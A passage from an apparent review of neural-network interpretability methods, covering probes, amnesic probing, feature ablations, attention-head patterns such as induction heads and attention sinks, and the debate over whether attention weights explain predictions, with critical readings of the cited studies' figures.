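If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, the hidden states identify the sentence exactly, so by the same theory they contain as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward consequence and conclude that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

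This is a strong argument against using the most powerful probe to compare layers. By the same reasoning, a perfect probe would score equally well on every layer after the embeddings. The layers differ in how easily a probe can extract the property, and measuring that requires either a limited probe, such as a linear one, or a score that penalizes complexity, such as description length.

Simple probes, however, miss information that a layer encodes in a more complicated form. In Hewitt and Liang's grammatical dependency task, a network with two hidden layers was still more accurate than the simpler probe after they had tuned both for selectivity (92.8% against 91.0%). *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes a compromise, which is to try probes of varying complexity and report those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. Although the two theories conflict, Belinkov says later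 work found their baselines, control tasks and control functions, almost equivalent both in theory and in experiments.

### Scores that come from the dataset

A probe's score may also reflect the structure of the labels. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Explain't* for studies that predict the meanings of words from their embeddings. They used three collections of word features. The McRae and Buchanan collections list thousands of features that a concept may or may not have. The Binder collection rates 535 words on 62 numerical scales.

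They trained a linear regression method and a small neural network to predict these features from BERT's embeddings. For McRae and Buchanan, they measured F1@10, which compares the ten features the method ranks highest with the correct ones. For Binder, they used a rank correlation. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

They then repeated the predictions with random numbers and with shuffled features, which kept only the range of values and the proportion of empty entries. They also had the method predict each table of features from itself to find the highest score it could reach.

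| Features to predict | McRae (F1@10) | Buchanan (F1@10) | Binder (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Ceiling for real | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Ceiling for shuffled | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Shuffling removed roughly 60% to 67% of the score in each collection, yet Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones. Their figures don't support their conclusion that the structure of the datasets, rather than meaningful semantic knowledge, drives the results. The shuffled McRae score is close to its ceiling only because shuffling lowered the ceiling to 0.13, and the shuffled Binder score is about half of its ceiling.

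A score can be misleading without the right comparisons. A score of 0.25 is 93% of what the method could achieve, even though the scale ends at 1. Random numbers are also too weak a baseline, because a method can score 0.10 on McRae without any correct features to learn from. This is probably because some features are much more common than others, so predicting the common ones for every word earns some points.

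Two further tests are less damaging to the method than they seem. When the researchers replaced each word's true category with a random one (a dog might no longer be an animal), the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. But they left the other features unchanged, so the score could fall far only if categories made up a large share of the features. They also replaced the Binder ratings with differences in word length and still obtained high correlations. A high score therefore needn't reflect meaning, but BERT's embeddings may well contain information about word length, in which case the method correctly found it.

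These experiments use only BERT's embeddings, so they can't show whether later layers add semantic information. The paper's tests of attention are separate.

### Decodable or used

None of the checks so far tests whether the model uses the property. In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed that probes can sometimes recover a property even when it is useless for the model's task. As Belinkov describes the method, they trained models on control datasets, in which every example had the same value for some property. If every sentence has a plural subject, for instance, the subject's number can't help the model with its task. This check takes a lot of computation because it requires training a new model for each property.

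Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced the same year, works on a model that has already finished training. It removes a property from the hidden states and tests whether the output changes. The removal method is iterative null-space projection. A researcher trains a linear probe with weights w and subtracts from each hidden state the part that lies along w:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

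With weights of (2, −1) and a hidden state of (1.2, 0.4), w · h is 2 and ‖w‖² is 5, so the new hidden state is (0.4, 0.8). The probe's weighted sum is now 0 for this and every other phrase, so it no longer separates singular from plural. The researcher trains a new probe on the altered hidden states and repeats the process until no linear probe does better than guessing.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues found that a property's probe accuracy need not match its importance to the model. Later work added that testing a property's importance by removing it requires removing all of it, since the model can use what remains, and removing only that property, since unrelated damage may also change the output.

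Researchers still use this method, often to remove a single direction. Tiwari and colleagues used a finer version to test a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". The experiment had six steps.

1. Fit the probe. It was a single direction in the hidden state at layer 20, at the last token of the prompt, and it separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.
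2. Split the hidden states into features. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a fixed set. These directions are the features, and this autoencoder had 16,384 of them.
3. Rank the features by how closely their directions align with the probe's.
4. Rank them again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to a small change in each one.
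5. Form three sets of equal size: shared features, which are near the top of both rankings; probe-only features, which are near the top of the probe's ranking but not the model's; and random features.
6. Subtract one set at a time from the hidden states, let the model finish its computation, and count how many answers flip.

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations hadn't simply broken it. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's score than the shared ones did, although they changed fewer answers.

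The researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output, but this doesn't fully explain their advantage. The 16 features ranked highest on influence alone flipped only 5.4% of answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared features. A better reason for caution is that 27% is a favourable figure. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%, a much smaller gap.

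Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers are independent of what the probe detects. Removing 16 features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their activity in the hidden states flipped 17.6%. But the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features affected the answers.

Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation pushed the model towards "False" whether or not the statement was true. Tiwari and colleagues ran the main experiment on one layer of one model, so the percentages may differ in other layers or models.

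A probe can also point to the wrong part of a model. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that each have one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them. Probes could decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing directions there never selectively harmed spatial reasoning. Partly removing one direction from the generation pathway reduced accuracy on spatial problems in plain text by 16.8 percentage points more than on logic problems in BAGEL, and by 8.0 points more in Janus-Pro.

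### Right in the hidden state, wrong in the answer

Yuchi and colleagues' probes compared numbers more accurately than the models' own answers did. Other researchers have probed models specifically on questions they get wrong. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assigned one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, followed by a question about KEY1. The prompts included stretches of 256 filler tokens, in which the wrong word appeared 12 more times. When the model chose a wrong word, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time.

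Karim and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 2%, because there were about 50 candidate words. This comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because each prompt assigned only two words to keys. A probe that detected those two and picked one at random would be right about half the time. The wrong word's repetitions might also have helped the probe rule it out. The result was weaker in other conditions. With 512 filler tokens, the probe recovered the right word in 39.0% of wrong answers. In a task where the model had to give the first of several words assigned to the same key, the figures were 35.4% and 12.4% at the two distances.

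Interventions gave better evidence of where the errors arise. In three related small models, the researchers patched activations from runs with harmless filler into runs where the model failed. Patching some of the late attention steps moved the output towards the right word, while patching some of the late MLP steps moved it away.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tests whether models use the information that probes can decode, at several points in training. It covers six sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. At every size, probes had an AUC of at least 0.990 by training step 1,000, the first point tested. Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden states and measured whether the model's preference for the right answer changed more than it did with random directions of the same length. This had no detectable effect in 43 of the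 48 combinations of model size and training step. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the model worse.

Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The experiment gives better support for their becoming readable than for their later becoming causal, because the probe's direction had no detectable effect even at the end of training. In the two largest models, the typical noise was greater than the largest effect in the whole study, so some effects may have been too small to detect, though stronger edits didn't produce detectable ones either. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models found a weaker version of the same pattern.

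The near-perfect probe scores also need the simplest check, which is to run the same probe on an untrained model. By step 1,000, the models had completed less than 1% of their training. Without this check, it isn't clear whether they had learned to represent the answer or whether the probe could already get it from the wording of the prompts.

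## Collecting and reading attention patterns

Attention patterns are easier to obtain than probe results. A head computes its attention weights to update the hidden states, so a researcher only needs to store them, without labels or training. The difficulty is that every head produces a table of weights for each text, so there are many tables and each describes only one text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through a version of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads, and each passage produced 144 tables.

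Researchers usually start by running one prompt through the model, storing a table of attention weights for each head in every layer, and displaying the tables as images in which brighter cells stand for larger weights. Some shapes recur. A vertical line means that many positions attend to the same token. A diagonal line means that each position attends to the token a fixed distance before it. Scattered bright dots mean that the head attends to different tokens at different points in the text. The researcher then forms a hypothesis, for instance that a head connects the object of a verb to the verb, and tests it on many other prompts. This test is essential because a few of the hundreds of tables will look meaningful by chance.

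Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, explain where these shapes come from in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Both models bring in position by rotating the queries and keys, a design called rotary position embedding. Leaving out the scaling, the score that position t gives to an earlier position i is

$$a_{t,i} = q_t^\top R_{t-i}\, k_i$$

where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the two positions. If a head's query barely changes from one token to the next, and the entries that dominate the score rotate slowly, the head keeps favouring the same keys and a vertical line appears. If the keys are nearly identical too, only distance is left to tell them apart, which produces a diagonal. In one Qwen head with a strong diagonal, the similarity was 0.99 for the queries and 0.96 for the keys. Heads whose queries change sharply produce the scattered dots. A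 researcher can therefore infer from the shape how much a head's queries vary.

### Averaging by relation

The obvious way to get beyond a single prompt is to average the tables cell by cell. This rarely works, because position 7 holds a different word in every prompt. The solution is to choose a relation between tokens, find the cells that match it in each prompt, and average only those. If R is the set of all matching pairs across all prompts, and A is the attention weight in row i and column j of the relevant table, the score is

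$$S_R = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{(i,j) \in R} A_{i,j}$$

Suppose a head connects objects to their verbs, and a researcher runs three sentences in which every word is one token.

| Prompt | Row 5, column 2 | From object to verb |
|---|---|---|
| Ana fixed the old bike | 0.7 ("bike" to "fixed") | 0.7 ("bike" to "fixed") |
| The boy ate hot soup | 0.1 ("soup" to "boy") | 0.6 ("soup" to "ate") |
| Every morning the nurse reads a letter | 0.1 ("reads" to "morning") | 0.8 ("letter" to "reads") |
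| Average | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The average for the relation shows what the head does, whereas the average for the fixed cell hides it by mixing three unrelated pairs of words. The two methods agree for a few relations because those relations depend only on position. For example, the previous token is always one column to the left of the diagonal, and the first token is always in column 1.

Another common score is the percentage of cases where the head puts its largest weight on the right word. Either score needs a baseline, since the words in many relations are typically a certain distance apart. In English the subject often comes immediately before the verb, so a head that always attends to the previous word would seem to find subjects. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) studies four heads in GPT-2, an early decoder-only model from OpenAI. Earlier researchers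 had selected these heads by requiring that the largest weight at the verb fall on the subject at least 10% more often than the previous-word rule would predict.

When the tokenizer splits a word, Clark and colleagues add up the attention weights going to its pieces and average the weights coming from them, so that the weights from each word still sum to 1. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) merges tokens in the same way for decoder-only models. Heads in those models can't attend to later words, so each pair of words has only one attention weight to score.

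Averaging by relation means the results don't depend on a single prompt, but the researcher has to choose the relation first, just as they have to choose a property for a probe. For grammatical relations, somebody also has to annotate the sentences.

### Previous-token and induction heads

A previous-token head produces a bright line just below the diagonal. BERT has four heads that put more than half their weight on the previous token, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8. Another five do the same for the next token, which heads in a decoder-only model can't do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by their average weight on the previous token in random text. The top two are head 11 in layer 4 and head 2 in layer 2, counting from 0.

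These heads matter partly because induction heads depend on them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes an induction head as one that attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Suppose a text mentions "Maria Lopez" and later "Maria" again. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds information about "Maria" to the hidden state at "Lopez". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Maria" uses that information to attend to "Lopez" and makes "Lopez" a more likely next token. The mechanism requires two attention steps in a row, so a one-layer model can't implement it.

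To score induction heads, researchers use random tokens repeated in the same order, so that neither grammar nor familiar phrases can account for the pattern. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use N = 1,000 common tokens followed by the same 1,000 again and calculate

$$S_{\text{induction}} = \frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

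In the sequence A B C D A B C D, N is 4. The relevant cells are row 5, column 2 (the second A attending to the first B), row 6, column 3, and row 7, column 4. Weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in these cells would give a score of 0.8. In the image, the cells form a diagonal line three places below the main diagonal. A duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the same token, produces a line one place below that.

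The attention pattern covers only half of Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head. The head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to, which depends on its value and output matrices. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore checks separately whether a head's output points towards the copied token. The standard score also misses heads that attend to the last token of a multi-token concept instead of the very next token, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) introduces a second score for these.

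Induction heads appear in different layers in different models, so their location in one model is a poor guide to their location in another. In Olsson and colleagues' models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads were in the first half of the layers, while in small models without MLPs they were in the last layer. Bajaj and colleagues found that the distribution of induction heads across layers differed considerably between Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size.

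### Grammatical heads in BERT

Clark and colleagues tested whether individual heads in BERT follow grammatical relations. They used newspaper sentences in which annotators had marked the word that each word depends on, and counted how often each head put its largest weight on the correct word. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar test to a larger version of BERT with 384 heads, but ignored which word in each pair depended on the other. Both studies compared the heads with a baseline rule that always picks the word at the most common distance.

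| Relation | Clark: best head | Clark: distance rule | Htut: best head | Htut: distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% | 96.3% | 56.7% |
| Object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% | 86.4% | 40.5% |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 40.4% |

The results for objects and determiners are impressive, particularly because nobody trained BERT on grammar. For adjectives, the best head barely improves on the rule. Picking the best of 384 heads inflates the scores, but it can't explain them. When Htut and colleagues picked the best head for each of these relations from a BERT model with random weights, those heads scored only 11% to 17%.

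No single head did well on every grammatical relation. Clark and colleagues' best head across all relations was right 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues also converted each head's weights into a complete tree for the sentence, by finding the tree whose links had the largest total weight. Even though they supplied the correct root word, the trees weren't much better than those from a rule that attaches each word to its neighbour.

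The grammar might instead be spread over many heads. To test this, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights of all 144. The probability that word j depends on word i was

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k A^{(k)}_{i,j} + u_k A^{(k)}_{j,i}\right)$$

with two trained weights, w and u, for each head k. This probe found 61% of the links. A second version, which could adjust the weight of each head according to the two words involved, found 77%. It did so with the help of GloVe embeddings, which are word vectors from a separate, older system.

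Attention accounts for only part of the study's 77%. A small network given only the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words found 58%, so the attention patterns added a substantial 19 points. This gain depends on training. With attention patterns from a BERT model whose layers had random weights, the second probe found just 30%. Because the probe combined heads from every layer, its score doesn't show which layers contain the grammar.

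Clark and colleagues also measured how much the attention weights of each pair of heads differed on the same tokens. Heads in the same layer often had similar weights, which gives some support to describing a layer as a unit rather than describing each head separately.

### Attention sinks

Most of the attention weight in a typical model goes to tokens with little meaning. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of it went to the separator, a token that marks the end of each passage of text. The separator usually occurred twice in 128 tokens, so an even spread would have given it about 1.6%. Clark and colleagues suggest that heads attend to it when their particular function doesn't apply. In the head that connects objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes to the weight on the separator also made little difference to BERT's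 output.

Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. In decoder-only models the sink is usually the first token, often a marker for the start of the text, and it appears as a bright vertical line at the left edge of the pattern. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, count the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold ε:

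$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell,h} \mathbf{1}\left(\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{(\ell,h)}_{i,1} > \varepsilon\right)$$

for L layers of H heads and a text of T tokens. With a threshold of 0.8, and 170 prompts, the rate was 46% for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73% for the one with 70 billion and 78% for the one with 405 billion.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Bajaj and colleagues, who report an average induction score of 0.34 for the smallest of these models, with most heads scoring about the same. A head that puts over 0.8 of its weight on the first token has less than 0.2 left for all other tokens. Unless the two teams' methods differ in some other way, many heads must put less weight on the first token when the prompt is repeated random words. Even an average over many prompts would then depend heavily on the kind of prompt.

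One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows how a sink works. It puts nearly all its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the start marker. The marker's value vector is very short, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a marker whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on a word whose value vector has length 5. The marker contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the word one of length 0.5, so the word has the larger effect despite its smaller attention weight. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* corrects for this by taking the value vectors into account when it scores heads.

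The choice of prompts can hide a head's function. In a set without apostrophes, for example, the apostrophe head would look like a sink with no other function.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Attention repeatedly averages vectors from different positions, which could eventually make them too similar, and a sink lets a head avoid this averaging. The best evidence comes from small models they trained themselves. Those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. They also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B and found that the effect spread further when they removed the start marker. This test is weaker because removing the marker can disrupt a model in other ways. In one of their small models, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

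Attention sinks, like hidden-state clusters, can be used to summarize a whole model in a single curve. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, average the attention weight on the start marker over all positions and then all heads in a layer, which gives one number per layer. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models they tested, the curve was high in the deeper layers, and in Llama it was also high in some early ones.

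### Treating patterns as images

All these scores require someone to define a relation first. We can instead treat the tables as images and let a second network learn which shapes recur. Image networks suit this task because they can recognize a shape wherever it appears. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that when a phrase moves to a different place in a text, the individual weights change but the strong links between its tokens move with it. A repeated passage produces a diagonal line, which extra tokens shift but leave diagonal.

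Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) took this idea much further in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They studied three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They took Java files that StarCoder2 hadn't trained on, cut them to 256 tokens, hid a span of 3 to 10 tokens in each and had the model fill it in. When the model was right, they sampled a quarter of the heads in each layer. They trained each of their networks on 72 million patterns.

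The network is a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. It divides each table of 256 by 256 weights into squares of 32 by 32. Of the 64 squares, 36 contain weights that a decoder can use, and the network has to fill in half of these from the other half. The reconstructions failed unless the researchers first took the logarithm of every weight, which kept a few very large weights from dominating the training. A weight of 0.5 is 100 times as large as one of 0.005, but their logarithms are −0.7 and −5.3.

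Patterns from all the models have the same dimensions, so the researchers could test each autoencoder on models it was not trained on. The table gives the average reconstruction error, in thousandths.

| Autoencoder trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

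Swapping autoencoders between the two smaller models raised the error by only 7–9% compared with using each model's own autoencoder. Swaps involving the largest model raised it by 22–40%, more than the "minor increase" that Katzy and colleagues describe. All three models belong to one family, so we don't know whether an autoencoder trained on StarCoder2 would work on Llama.

The researchers next collected patterns for 11 tasks, such as filling in a variable name, a number, an operator or the end of a line. They used 10,000 inputs per task and included every head, which produced 79 million to 211 million patterns per model. The autoencoder turned each pattern into 512 numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped the patterns of each head separately. Some clusters had familiar shapes, including diagonals and vertical lines. Others were nested squares, which the researchers hadn't seen described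 before. Within a cluster, the lines could move or fade while the overall shape stayed the same.

One of the 11 tasks was a control with random tokens as input. Few recognizable shapes appeared, and no squares, so the squares depend on the text. However, the researchers judged this by eye from examples and didn't measure it. The number of clusters varied with depth. In the 7B model, many heads had a wide range of patterns, especially in later layers, while most heads in the 3B model had only a few.

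The final test was whether the patterns could predict if the model's answer was right. For each answer, a classifier received only the cluster that each head's pattern belonged to. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was between 55% and 60% for variable names and text strings, and reached just over 70% for line endings in the 15B model. A few heads accounted for most of the predictive power, and these heads differed from task to task.

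These results are modest but real, and a study of a single prompt could not have produced them. It is less clear what the classifier detects. Attention patterns reflect features of the text, such as line breaks and repetition, so the classifier may partly be recognizing files that are easy to complete, rather than detecting how the model arrived at its answer. Comparing it with a classifier given only the text, or with the model's confidence, would help settle this, but Katzy and colleagues report neither comparison.

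The study is the best answer so far to the criticism that attention analysis is tied to single prompts, but its findings are still tied to one kind of input. Every pattern comes from exactly 256 tokens of Java. The researchers chose code because a parser can find thousands of comparable gaps in it, which is much harder in ordinary prose. They trained the autoencoder only on patterns from correct answers, so it may represent patterns from wrong answers less well. The autoencoder also receives only the attention weights, so it can't distinguish two heads with the same diagonal pattern, even if one carries a variable's type and the other its name.

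Some researchers compare the heads' weight matrices, which requires no input text. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those a later head reads from. In GPT-2 small, they found a large overlap between previous-token heads and the keys of induction heads, as expected from the account of induction above. However, they first had to score the heads' attention patterns on actual text to identify the previous-token and induction heads.

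## Checking what an attention pattern shows

An attention pattern alone doesn't show that the attention caused the model's output. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight at "cabinet" on "keys", and the model then writes "are". The model might have written "are" even if the head had not attended to "keys".

A head may attend strongly to a token but move very little information from it. For example, when the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B puts nearly all its attention weight on a start marker, it moves little because the marker's value vector is very short.

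The column labels can also be misleading. The labels are the input tokens, but a head in layer 20 attends to hidden states, and the 19 earlier attention layers may have added information from other tokens to each hidden state.

Finally, the model may compute its answer another way, through the residual stream or the MLPs, so removing the head may not change the output.

### The 2019 dispute

Researchers first fought over this using recurrent models. In these classifiers, a network called an LSTM reads a text and produces one hidden state h per word. A single attention step then averages the hidden states, using weights α, and a final layer with weights θ turns the average into a prediction:

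$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

Many papers displayed attention weights as a heatmap over the words and treated it as an explanation of the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They found that neither was reliably true. One of their measures was the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input. The rank correlation between weights and gradients, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball.

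They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights, either by shuffling them at random or by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights typically changed that output by 0.006.

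This can happen because, in the formula, averaging the hidden states and then scoring the result is the same as scoring each hidden state and averaging the scores. If the scores at three words are −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, every possible set of attention weights gives an average between −4.7 and −4.5, and so a prediction between 0.009 and 0.011. An LSTM can easily produce such similar scores because it passes information along the text, so the hidden state at "was" may already reflect "waste". When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

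In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an attention weight to zero and rescaled the others, so that weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Zeroing the largest weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the model still chose the same class.

They also removed items one at a time, in order of either attention weight or gradient, until the model changed its choice. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention step, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The comparison slightly favored the gradients, since they measured influence on that particular choice and the weights didn't. But in models with no mixing, the choice changed after far fewer removals, and the attention order did about as well as the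 gradient order or better. Both teams' results therefore suggest that mixing is a large part of the problem.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be true even if it isn't the only one.

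They began by checking whether the models needed attention at all. On news articles, fixing all the weights to be equal reduced the F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Such a task can't settle whether attention explains anything. They then trained complete models, which they called adversaries, to match an original model's predictions while using different weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

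Here a is the adversary and b the original. The first term penalizes differences between their predictions, the second rewards differences between their attention weights, and λ sets the balance. The adversaries made similar predictions to the originals with different attention weights, though these weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

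The last test gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processed each word without its context. The table shows the network's F1 scores on two sets of medical records and two sets of film reviews.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
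| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly pick out informative words, but that doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. Nor do the adversary's low scores show that its weights misrepresent its own computation. The adversary could have attended to an uninformative word whose hidden state contained information from elsewhere in the text, which the simple network couldn't use.

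Wiegreffe and Pinter claim less than their title suggests. They distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which match how the model reached its prediction. Attention weights may still provide plausible explanations. They say the adversaries should give pause to anyone hoping to find the single faithful explanation.

### What carries over to transformers

These classifiers had one attention step just before the output and no path around it. A transformer has many heads and a residual stream that bypasses all of them, so the weights of any one head could easily matter less. Serrano and Smith warned that self-attention with several heads might behave differently from the models they tested.

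Attention may be easier to interpret in transformers than in recurrent classifiers in one respect. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suspected that recurrent classifiers are hard to interpret because their training doesn't reward preserving information about individual words. Their proposed remedies included adding each word's embedding to its hidden state and training the model to predict masked words. BERT already has residual connections, which also add earlier representations to later ones, and it is trained to predict masked words. Decoder-only models have residual connections too, but they are trained to predict the next token, which rewards preserving the current one less.

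The problem of alternative weights does carry over. In BERT's base model, each head's value vectors have 64 entries. For a text of 100 tokens, a set of 100 weights gives the same weighted sum if it satisfies 65 equations, one for each entry and one to make the weights add up to 1. There are more weights than equations, so infinitely many solutions exist. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues that we can't assume different weights would have changed the prediction, because the same prediction can come from different weights. It suggests looking for sets of similar weights that lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, however, since a head's queries and keys may be unable to produce most of the alternatives.

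Attention weights can be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies models that have been told not to use a particular word. In the conditions where most failures occurred, the average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that determined the outcome.

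### Misleading patterns in models that work

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The models had to continue sequences of brackets in which every closing bracket matches the most recent unmatched opening one, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The obvious method is to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this.

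Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a head. Under certain assumptions about the first layer, it can predict perfectly at any length if matched brackets cancel each other out. Even equal attention to every position can work. For example, if the second layer's value vectors for the sequence "[()" are a for "[", b for "(" and −b for ")", their average is (a + b − b)/3, or a/3, which still identifies "[" as the bracket to close. Models with attention fixed at equal weights predicted the brackets with over 99% accuracy.

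Ordinary training also led to many different patterns. The researchers trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points and compared their attention patterns on the same sequence by summing the squared differences between attention weights. The average difference was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns, although models of this kind were at least 97% accurate. The average was only 0.24 in models with a restricted first layer, so a model's design can make patterns much more consistent.

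A readable pattern can also be irrelevant to the output. Wen and colleagues formalize this by proving that, whatever query and key matrices a transformer has, some choice of its final output weights makes every output zero. The proof sets those weights and their biases to zero. This establishes that attention alone can't determine what a model does, but no useful model has output weights and biases that are all zero.

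The trained models, whose task was to copy each bracket to the output, are better evidence. A one-layer model did this with over 90% accuracy while appearing to attend only to closing brackets. A four-layer model was over 96% accurate, and its layers had equally readable patterns, such as attending to closing brackets or to brackets of a certain type. None of these patterns helps with copying. The models could copy without them because the residual stream already contains each bracket at the right position.

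Copying is an unusually favourable case for this argument, and the researchers show selected examples without counting how common they are. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model can't rely on the residual stream alone, because some head has to move the information that "keys" is plural to a later position. The copying results are still a reason to doubt that a particular head with a readable attention pattern is responsible.

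Abdelhalim and colleagues examined whether attention heads in language models connect words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". When they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, the attention maps still looked linguistically structured.

This is a useful warning against judging maps by eye, but it is hard to conclude more from it. The researchers do not give scores for these tests, say how much noise they used or define "linguistically structured", and they name only one model, BERT, in an illustration. Some structure should survive, since a previous-token head can produce the same diagonal whatever the words are. Measured scores can also reveal damage that is not visible in a map. For example, Htut and colleagues' grammar scores were far lower for a BERT model with random weights than for the trained one.

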